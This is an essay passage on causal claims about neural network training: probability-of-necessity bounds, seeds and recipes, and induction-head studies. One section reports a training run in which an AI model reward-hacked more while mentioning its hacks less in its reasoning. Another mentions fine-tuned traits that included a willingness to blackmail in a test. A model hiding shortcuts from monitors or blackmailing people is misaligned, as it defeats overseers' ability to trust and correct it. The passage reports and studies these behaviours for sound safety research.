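Kleinberg and Mishra (2010), in *The Temporal Logic of Token Causes*, turned the principle into a procedure for ranking possible causes of a single event. If it's uncertain whether a cause occurred, they multiply its strength by the probability that it did. They also build time limits into the general claims. If smoking causes lung cancer after 15 to 30 years, a cancer that appears two days after someone's first cigarette doesn't count as an instance of that claim.

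They accept that something can be a singular cause without being a general one. But their procedure examines such candidates only if no significant general cause was present, so it is better at finding general causes than at finding exceptions like Watson. For run 301, the strength of recipe A relative to B is −0.1, which would put A at the bottom of the list even if M depended on A.

The support of 0.6 is a different quantity from the probability that A produced M in run 17, so it also doesn't mean that this probability is 60%.

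### The probability of necessity

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. For training recipes, it is the share of recipe A runs with mechanism M that would have lacked M under recipe B.

The tallies limit this share, provided the experimenter assigned recipes independently of seeds. Let pA and pB be the rates of M under A and B, and let x be the share of seeds that give M under both recipes. Recipe A gives M for a share pA of all seeds. For a share x, recipe B would have given M too, so the probability of necessity is

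PN = (pA − x) / pA.

Separate tallies don't reveal x, but x can't be larger than pA or pB. If pA and pB add up to more than 1, the two groups of seeds must also overlap by at least pA + pB − 1. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of x into the formula gives

max(0, (pA − pB)/pA) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − pB)/pA).

For rates of 0.8 and 0.2, PN lies between 0.75 and 1. Of the 100 seeds, 80 give M under A and 20 give M under B. If all 20 are among the 80, M depended on A in the other 60, so PN is 60/80, or 0.75. If none are, M depended on A in all 80, so PN is 1. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further data or assumptions.

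The same calculation shows how much the boulder and plant examples prove. The table sets the chance of death at zero if nobody pushes the boulder.

| Cause and alternative | Probability of the effect with the cause | With the alternative | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A rather than B, small models | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Recipe A rather than B, large models | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 to 0.8 |
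| Watson's push rather than Moriarty's | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| Watson's push rather than none | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spraying rather than not spraying | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| The 90% spray rather than the 99% spray | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 to 1 |

Eells's thesis is right for the cases that inspired it. When a cause lowers the probability of its effect from 0.9 to 0.1, the two probabilities alone imply nothing about whether a particular effect depended on the cause. But the thesis is too strong for causes that greatly raise the probability of their effects. For example, someone who knows only the tallies for small models can say that M probably depended on recipe A in run 17.

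The table also supports Hitchcock's view that the alternative matters, since changing it takes us from complete uncertainty about Watson's push to certainty. Background knowledge can also remove uncertainty. We are confident that the plant would have survived without the spray, because defoliants don't save plants that would otherwise have died. If they never do, every sprayed plant that survives would have survived unsprayed, and the probability of necessity is 0.

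### Why 0.75 is only a lower bound

In the paired table for the 100 seeds, the probability of necessity is 65/80, or about 0.81, which is within the bounds but above 0.75. The difference comes from the five seeds for which A prevented M. If r is the share of seeds for which A prevents M, then

PN = (pA − pB + r) / pA,

which here is (0.8 − 0.2 + 0.05)/0.8. The lower bound is exact only when r is zero. Tian and Pearl call this assumption *monotonicity*, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention".

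The assumption is doubtful for a training recipe, though it may be reasonable for a poison. Training is so sensitive to early changes that switching recipes will probably prevent M in some networks, even if it causes M in many more. If the outcomes under the two recipes were independent, the probability of necessity would be 1 − pB, or 0.8.

Epidemiologists often write the lower bound as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, pA/pB. For recipe A, RR is 4. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a defendant responsible when the relative risk is above 2, because the exposure then seems more likely than not to have caused the harm. They point out that this rule is conservative. If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above 0.5, but the probability can also exceed 0.5 when the relative risk is lower.

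The tallies are also samples. With 100 runs of each recipe, the 95% confidence interval for the lower bound is about 0.63 to 0.83. More runs would shrink this interval but would never close the gap between 0.75 and 1, which exists because we don't know how the two recipes' outcomes match up seed by seed.

More knowledge of the causes can narrow the bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a general method for using such partial knowledge. In the example, suppose half the seeds give initial weights with some measurable feature. When the feature is present, M appears in all the recipe A networks and 10% of the recipe B networks. When it is absent, the rates are 60% and 30%. The overall rates are still 0.8 and 0.2, but run 17's probability of necessity is now exactly 0.9 if it has the feature and between 0.5 and 1 if it doesn't.

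These calculations assume that the choice of recipe was unrelated to the seed. A team that looks at a run's early results before deciding how to continue it breaks this assumption. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how misleading an experiment can be about a particular case when the assumption fails.

In a randomized trial, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it. The probability of necessity is the probability that someone who took the drug and died would have lived without it. The formula for its lower bound gives only 0.125 here. But outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, two of 1,000 people who took the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who didn't. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people (1.4%) would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The people who didn't take it account for all 28 of those deaths, so both people who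 took the drug and died would have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 1.

### Cases that a cause only hastened

The probability of necessity counts only runs that would have lacked M under B. Recipe A might also have helped produce M in some runs that would have had M under B too. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, warn that epidemiologists often confuse the two counts.

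Suppose soldiers are exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, and 24 of them develop leukemia over the next 20 years, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. The six extra cases are a quarter of the total. If the radiation made every leukemia appear five years early, it contributed to all 24 cases, even though 18 of the soldiers would still have become ill within the 20 years. If it instead caused mutations in six soldiers and had no effect on the other 18, it contributed to only 25% of the cases. The data would be the same either way, even with more soldiers, so only knowledge of the biology can distinguish the two possibilities.

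Rabies is an extreme case. Before modern medicine, it killed everyone who developed symptoms, but all its victims from 1860 would have been dead by 1980 anyway, so it did not change how many of them were dead by then.

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, a review of methods in epidemiology, calls it a common fallacy to treat the excess rate as the probability that an exposure contributed to someone's disease. The same mistake would be easy to make about run 17. A may have contributed to M even with the 15 seeds that give M under both recipes, by producing it through a faster route, long before B would have. So 0.81 is the share of networks in which M depended on A, and the share in which A contributed to M could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.

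Saved checkpoints can help here, as they did with the textbook and the forum. If M forms earlier under A than under B with the same seed, then A at least made it form sooner.

### What data about groups can't show

The statistician Philip Dawid has written repeatedly about the gap between groups and individuals. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) distinguishes the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Trials are good at answering questions about effects, such as whether aspirin would relieve Ann's headache. An example of a question about causes is whether the aspirin Ann took made her headache go away. The paper describes the relevance of epidemiologists' evidence to an individual case as "at best indirect".

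Dawid (2014), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, explains that when someone was exposed and then fell ill, data about other people can typically only bound the probability that the exposure caused the illness. In an example from *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017), exposed people are 2.5 times as likely to die as unexposed people, so the probability that an exposed person's death was due to the exposure is between 0.6 and 1. According to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), some of this uncertainty would remain even with the best and most extensive data possible.

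No amount of medical data reveals x, the share of people who would have had the same outcome with or without the exposure. For networks whose training repeats exactly, same-seed reruns reveal the corresponding share. Dawid's caution still applies to anyone who has only the tallies, and to recipes with no clear same-seed counterpart.

Even a probability of 0.81 describes run 17 only as a member of a group. With that run's seed, M either depended on recipe A or didn't, and someone who knows nothing else about the run can reasonably be 81% confident that it did.

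### From one network to the recipe

Suppose the experimenter reruns run 17 with recipe B and gets N instead of M. Then M depended on A in that run, so recipe A *can* produce M.

Claims this weak are useful in law. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology* that people who sue over a toxic substance must prove both general causation, meaning that the substance can cause the injury in anyone at all, and that it caused their own injury. General causation in this sense follows from a single proven case.

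A general tendency doesn't follow from singular claims. In large models, M appears at a rate of 0.5 under recipe A and 0.6 under recipe B. These rates are compatible with M depending on A for as many as 40% of seeds, as long as A prevents M for another 50%. An experimenter could therefore find several large networks in which A produced M and still be wrong to conclude that A makes M more likely than B does.

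One success also implies almost nothing about how often A produces M. If the experimenter picked run 17's seed at random, a single success gives a 95% lower bound of 0.05 on the share of seeds for which M depends on A. If the experimenter picked run 17 because it had M, the bound applies only to networks trained with recipe A that have M. Researchers are especially likely to study a network closely when it has done something unusual.

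A researcher also can't safely infer a general claim from the steps observed in one run. Suppose that in run 17, recipe A led to an early feature, which led to M. Many philosophers think singular causation is transitive, so that A caused M. But even if both steps are also general tendencies, A may not tend to produce M. Hitchcock illustrates this faulty inference with an argument from a group of Princeton alumni, who claimed that access to contraception causes pregnancy because it causes sexual activity, which causes pregnancy.

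His invented numbers make both steps true. Access raises the probability of sexual activity from 0.4 to 0.5, and nobody gets pregnant without it. But access also raises the share of sexually active students who use contraception from 0.4 to 0.8, and using it cuts their risk of pregnancy from 0.7 to 0.05. The probability of pregnancy is then

0.4 × (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.176

without access, and

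0.5 × (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.09

with it. Recipe A could likewise make the early feature more common while also making it much less likely to lead to M. Studying how run 17 developed would reveal the feature, but only further runs would show whether the recipe makes M more common overall.

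## Which claim each kind of study supports

Researchers rarely know both how often a recipe produces a mechanism and what one network would have become under another recipe. They may have a single finished model, the checkpoints of one run, or a few retrained networks. A study's design limits which causal claims it can support, and the verbs in a paper sometimes imply more than the study supports.

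### A circuit in one finished model

Much of the best-known work on circuits concerns GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In 2023 Wang and colleagues explained how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They sorted the attention heads responsible into classes, including heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, heads that suppress the repeated name, and backup heads that can take over if the main ones fail. They varied the sentences and the activity inside the network, but they studied only one network from one training run.

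The analysis therefore supports a claim about how GPT-2 Small works. All it shows about the recipe is that it can produce a network with this circuit. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it also exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium, in a network trained with another seed, or at an earlier step of training.

The word "causal" is easy to misread in such studies. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, reports that a small circuit for continuing repeated patterns is "causally necessary in every model tested". Xu calls a circuit causal if disabling its heads hurts performance much more than disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers, and disabling every head in those layers brings performance close to zero. Xu runs these tests after training, so "causal" here refers to the circuit's effect on performance, not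 to what produced the circuit.

Xu also trained one small model, with 51 million parameters, from six seeds. The task was to read a secret code word in a text and repeat it when asked later. In one of the six networks, disabling four heads cut accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20, while disabling four other heads in the same layer did no harm. All six networks learned the task, but each used different heads. Someone who had studied only the first network could have identified its four heads correctly and still have been wrong to expect them in the next one. (As with any separately trained networks, a different list of heads doesn't have to mean a different mechanism.)

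An analysis sometimes finds structure that training did not create. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which saliency maps (which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output) and sparse autoencoders gave plausible interpretations of networks with random weights. Before attributing a structure to a training recipe, a researcher should repeat the analysis on the initial weights, which requires no extra training.

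### One run followed across checkpoints

Earlier checkpoints can change how researchers understand a finished network. Leavitt and Morcos found that neurons that respond to only one class of input harmed performance, though these neurons had once seemed a promising way to understand how networks work. Ranadive and colleagues later explained that the neurons were harmful because they were left over from early training, which studying the final checkpoint alone could not have revealed.

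The best-studied history is that of the *induction head*, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If B follows A in a text and A then appears again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict it again. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues followed language models through training and found that induction heads form abruptly and early. Around the same time, the models became much better at in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later text.

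The timing is some evidence that the heads produced the improvement, but it doesn't prove that they did. An earlier change might have caused both, or another circuit might have formed during the same part of training and produced most of the improvement. Checkpoints are better for ruling causes out. If M is already complete in run 17 at step 12,000, no later batch can have caused it to first appear.

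Barez and colleagues distinguish what the timing shows from the stronger claim that the formation of the heads caused the improvement. They also describe an experiment by Olsson and colleagues that provides evidence beyond timing. An induction head needs information about which token came before each position, and a head in an earlier layer normally supplies it. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that every head had this information from the start. The improvement then came earlier in models with two or more layers, and it also appeared in one-layer models, which usually lack it.

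This is much better evidence than timing alone, because changing when one event happened also changed when the other did. It still isn't conclusive, because the new architecture gave the extra information to every head and could have helped in-context learning in ways unrelated to induction heads.

Later work showed that the link is more complicated. According to Biderman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues showed in 2023 that in-context learning can be confined to an early stage of training. Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorize it in their weights. So even if induction heads produced the early improvement, they may not explain what the finished model does. Biderman and colleagues still count induction heads as a success story, since researchers have now examined the link throughout training and in many settings. That seems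 fair for the general claim that induction heads and in-context learning are connected, but it leaves open what induction heads contributed in any given run.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing which heads to follow. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) covers one training run for each of three public models in the billion-parameter class. Most of the induction heads in the finished models had appeared within about the first 1% of training, but other early heads later stopped working as induction heads. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads attended to the correct token 165 and 156 times as much as evenly spread attention would. By the end of training, those figures had fallen to 3 and 1. A plot of only the final heads would omit these losses and make the circuit look more stable than it was.

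Heads that put most of their attention on the first token of a text are an exception. They only grew in number, from 7 to 63 in one model and from 4 to 176 in another, and none dropped out of the group.

The vanished heads matter for claims about origin because an early head may have helped later ones form, which would make it a cause of the finished circuit but not part of it. Analyzing the finished model couldn't reveal such a head, and studying the checkpoints can only identify it as a candidate. Testing whether it was a cause would require disabling it during training and checking whether the later heads still formed.

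*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows how much such an intervention can add. The researchers used 19 numbers to describe the training of a simplified network. Three of them grew large, and together these three make an induction head. Based on the curves alone, the paper describes the falling loss as "driven by the emergence of the induction head". The researchers then retrained the network with only those three numbers free to change, and the head formed much as before, but slightly sooner.

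The second experiment supports "driven by" far better than the first because only the head could change, so any fall in the loss had to come from the head. But it doesn't show that the original network needed the head. If someone had frozen the three numbers and let the other 16 change, the network might have reached a low loss in another way, like run 17 with its spare collection of forum examples.

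### Changing the training to move a mechanism

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen et al., 2023) studies language models that learn by filling in missing words. During a brief stretch of training, some attention heads start to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and the loss falls steeply. The heads then stop improving at this, while the loss keeps falling and the models acquire grammatical abilities.

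Chen and colleagues tested whether the attention structure matters for the abilities by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized attention between related words. This let them change when the structure formed. Biderman and colleagues write that the manipulation confirmed that the structure "precipitated a subsequent breakthrough in grammatical capabilities".

This experiment supports a claim about what the structure does for models trained in this way. Finding out how often ordinary training produces the structure requires runs without any intervention. The added term may also affect more than the timing of the structure. A penalty on attention between related words could impair a model's grammar directly, even if the structure were otherwise unimportant. Chen and colleagues also found that briefly suppressing the structure led to a better model, so its effects aren't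 all beneficial. They suggest that it competes with other strategies.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, intervened on the data instead, so their experiment bears more directly on recipes. They changed how much particular tokens counted towards the loss in a language model with 3 million parameters, and trained four seeds for each weighting. Suppressing the tokens that favour induction prevented induction heads from forming almost entirely, while giving those tokens more weight made the heads form sooner and match patterns more strongly. Ordinary networks had one induction head or sometimes two, while networks with a fourfold weighting often had three.

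Although the experiment used only four seeds, the effect is large enough to support the general claim that this change to the recipe makes induction heads much less likely, at least in tiny models. If all four ordinary networks formed induction heads and none of the four suppressed networks did, chance alone would divide the eight networks that way only one time in 70. The experiment would also support a singular claim about each network if the paired runs shared their initial weights and data order.

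The timing of an intervention can matter as much as its content. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) studied a small model that normally formed induction heads at around step 7,000, and gave extra weight to examples of repeated patterns during different 500-step windows. Extra weight between steps 4,000 and 4,500, or between 5,000 and 5,500, made induction heads develop early. The same treatment in earlier windows delayed them or left the model without stable ones. The paper concludes that extra weight outside the right phase "can prevent learning", and one example is enough to support a claim about what can happen. Whether more examples of repetition promote induction heads in this model depends on when the model sees them, so a claim that they do must specify the timing.

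The examples present when a mechanism appears aren't necessarily what produced it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that had the most influence on induction heads. The heads formed in a sudden jump, but the influential examples were spread evenly across training. When the researchers moved influential examples into the 100 steps around the jump, these consistently did better than random examples, whichever other stage they came from. Induction heads also continued to develop when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in those 100 steps.

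The masking experiment shows that most of the samples in the batches around the jump weren't needed to produce the heads. Someone with only the checkpoints might have concluded that those batches produced them. The researchers conclude that the jump happens "spontaneously" once the model has been trained on enough text, but this is slightly too strong, since the remaining 5% of those samples may have been sufficient.

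The two studies' findings about timing can both be true because the studies tested different things. In the masking study, the researchers changed which examples the model saw at a given time, and in the other, they changed when the model saw more of the same kind of example. An example from step 1,000 can be just as useful at step 1,400 as one from step 2,000, even if showing the model many examples of that kind at step 1,000 would have done harm.

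### A developer's account of an accidental penalty

Developers often learn about training from runs that went wrong, and they seldom repeat those runs. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe one at Google in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and a penalty for *reward hacking* (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) accidentally applied to that reasoning as well.

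Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was not part of any production model, so it supports no claim about how Gemini 4 Argon itself came to behave as it does. During the run, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26%, while words about hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

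These figures describe one run over time, so by themselves they're no better than a checkpoint series, since mentions of hacking might have declined anyway as training went on. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the scoring no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, mentions stayed roughly constant, which Google describes as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning "led to the verbalization decrease".

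That is a singular claim, and the comparison run substitutes for the same-seed rerun that would test it properly. But "comparable" is a weaker condition than "identical except for the penalty", and a pair of runs doesn't show how much such runs differ by chance. Chance variation is a concern here because mentioning a hack is rather similar to admitting a failure, and Feng and colleagues found that admissions of failure varied widely between runs of the same recipe.

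Google's claim is still probably right. Reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to write whatever lowers its score, so we would expect such a penalty to reduce mentions of hacking. The fact that the penalty was an accident also supports the claim. If engineers had introduced it because the model's reasoning was already changing, the change could have caused the penalty rather than the reverse.

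The sentence with "led to" covers only the fall in mentions of hacking. Google reports the comparison for those mentions, but not for the 26% increase in signs of hacking itself. The penalty could have caused that increase, but so could longer training on tasks with exploitable scoring.

Dragan and Popa present the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. That policy depends on the general claim that such penalties tend to make models hide what they're doing. One pair of runs shows that this can happen. That may be enough for a company deciding whether to take the risk, because it can choose to be cautious without knowing how often penalties have this effect.

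*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) shows how much a causal claim about training data can depend on the alternative the data is compared with. In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, a model learns to imitate sample answers, often written by another model, called its teacher. Gemini had picked up some odd traits at this stage, such as confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. For certain small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with a different teacher's removed both traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not.

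Whether those answers caused the traits depends on the comparison. The traits survived when the answers were deleted, so the answers apparently did not cause them compared with having no answers. Compared with another teacher's answers, they did make a difference, perhaps because the new answers counteracted traits that the rest of the data would have produced anyway. Engels and Nanda conclude that the traits come largely from the teacher, which is compatible with both results if the teacher's influence runs through much of the data. But an experimenter who tried only the deletion could have wrongly concluded that the teacher did not cause the traits.

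### Designs and claims

The table applies the main designs to the invented example. It assumes that the researchers can tell M from N.

| Design | How the network works | What recipe A tends to produce | What produced M in run 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint of run 17 | Yes, if interventions on the network confirm it | Only that A can be followed by M | Nothing beyond possible causes |
| A series of checkpoints from run 17 | Yes, at each checkpoint | Only that A can be followed by M | When M appeared, which rules out later causes |
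| Many seeds under A and under B | Only with a separate analysis | Yes, compared with B | A range for the probability that M depended on A |
| The same seeds under A and under B | Only with a separate analysis | Yes, compared with B | Whether M depended on A, if runs repeat exactly |
| Branching from a checkpoint of run 17 | Only with a separate analysis | How often M follows from that checkpoint, but not from the start | Whether an event made M more likely |
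| Intervention during training | What a mechanism contributes to later abilities, if the intervention targets it | Yes, with enough seeds on each side | Whether M depended on what changed, if a matching run without the change exists |

The best design depends on the claim, so designs further down the table aren't always better. Training many seeds under both recipes gives the best estimate of what A tends to do, but it doesn't show which heads in run 17 compute the answer. Studies in the last row also differ in which claim they support. Comparing one altered run with an otherwise identical run gives good evidence about that run but weak evidence about the recipe. Comparing twenty altered runs with twenty unaltered ones, all with fresh seeds, gives good evidence about the recipe but weak evidence about any single run.

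Combining designs helps where each one alone falls short. Suppose an experimenter has the two tallies, 80 and 20, and run 17's checkpoints, which show M forming right after a cut in the learning rate. The tallies make it likely that M depended on recipe A, and the timing suggests which part of the recipe to test. Rerunning run 17 without the cut would show whether M depended on the cut, and this takes far fewer runs than testing every part of the recipe in turn.

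### "Tends to", "drives", "led to" and "produced"

Someone who writes that recipe A *tends to* produce M is making the general claim, so readers should be able to find the number of seeds and the comparison recipe.

*Led to* is a past-tense success verb, so Google's sentence implies that both the penalty and the fall in mentions of hacking occurred in its run. "Giving evidence that" makes the claim more tentative without extending it to other runs. Hedging changes how much confidence an author expresses, but readers sometimes mistake it for a broader or narrower claim.

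*Produced* is also usually a claim about one run, but it can be true when "depended on" is false. If the textbook led to M in run 17, but the forum examples would have done so without it, the textbook produced M even though M didn't depend on it. An author who writes "produced" therefore needs some evidence about what happened during the run. An author whose only evidence is a rerun with a different outcome could more safely write "M would not have appeared without the textbook".

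The word *drives* can mean almost any of these. "Weight decay drives counting" could describe one network, a tendency across seeds, or how a finished model works. The present tense makes it sound like a law, even when the evidence is two curves from one run that fall at the same time. When *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses the word, the curves and the retrained network together support it for that simplified network. The same sentence would be much too strong for a large language model that researchers had only observed.

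Calling something "the cause" of a property claims more than calling it "a cause". Engels and Nanda write that SFT is "the cause for many safety relevant properties". This is natural shorthand for saying that the properties arise at that stage of training rather than another. Taken literally, it would leave out the earlier training that the fine-tuning builds on, just as "the seed produced M in run 17" leaves out the recipe.

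Researchers can also avoid causal verbs and write that a mechanism "emerges" or "forms". These are the safest words for a checkpoint series because they describe what appeared and when. However, they make it easy to forget that no one has explained why the mechanism appeared.

### Which differences count as noise

Biderman and colleagues argue that choosing what to average over is part of an explanation. Scientists building any theory have to decide what to explain, what to treat as a confounder and what to take as given. Temperature, for example, is a basic quantity in one theory and a measure of particle motion in another. Treating differences between seeds as noise is such a decision. It may well be a good one, but Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often make it without noticing.

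Many researchers train models almost entirely on English and then write about "language models", as if the choice of language were a minor detail. Under the *Bender Rule*, named after the linguist Emily Bender, authors should state which languages they studied. Under a similar rule for causal claims, they would state which seeds, model sizes and datasets they varied and which they kept the same.

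What to average over also depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that circuits are consistent at a high level across checkpoints and model sizes, but the components in them change considerably. Biderman and colleagues write that in that case, a sentence like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level because it describes a detail of one network. They want theories to describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across networks.

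That is good advice for learning what a recipe does, but it suits singular claims less well. A company about to release one model has to know whether that model contains a dangerous mechanism, and an average over other models is only indirect evidence. If neuron 347 is part of the mechanism in that model, an engineer who wants to remove the mechanism needs that detail, which the theory leaves out.

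Biderman and colleagues disagree with people who think chance rules out a theory of training. They argue that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with very random processes, and that statistics has worked well in both.

A more practical opposing view is that a single run is enough when outcomes barely vary. It would be odd to require 100 expensive training runs to confirm a result that never changes. The findings of Tigges and colleagues give this view some support, at least for high-level descriptions. Xu applies a similar rule to a different source of randomness, the choice of random heads to disable for comparison. Xu recommends at least five random draws when disabling random heads has a large or surprising effect, but considers one draw adequate when the effect is small and always in the same direction.

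The arithmetic is on this side too, up to a point. If a recipe gives M with probability p and N otherwise, two runs with different seeds agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Two runs of the same recipe produce the same mechanism with probability 0.98 when p = 0.99. For recipe A among small models, where p is 0.8, the probability is only 0.68, so a second team using that recipe would find a different mechanism from the first team nearly a third of the time.

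But one run can't show how large p is. Researchers have to estimate it from other evidence, usually smaller models or other outcomes of the same runs, and both can mislead. Baherwani and colleagues studied a copying task that all the largest networks learned but some small ones didn't, so small models would have made the large ones look less predictable than they are. In Feng and colleagues' runs, admissions of failure varied far more than the share of problems solved. A developer who saw how steady the share of problems solved was might have concluded that one run was enough to measure admissions of failure.

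The view also needs more care when someone compares two recipes. If one small model were trained with each, A would produce M and B would produce N 64% of the time. Both would produce the same mechanism 32% of the time, and in the remaining 4%, A would produce N and B would produce M. Large models develop M at a rate of 0.5 under A and 0.6 under B, so one run of each would show no difference half the time. In 30% of such comparisons, only B would produce M, correctly suggesting that B produces it more often. In the other 20%, only A would, wrongly suggesting the opposite.
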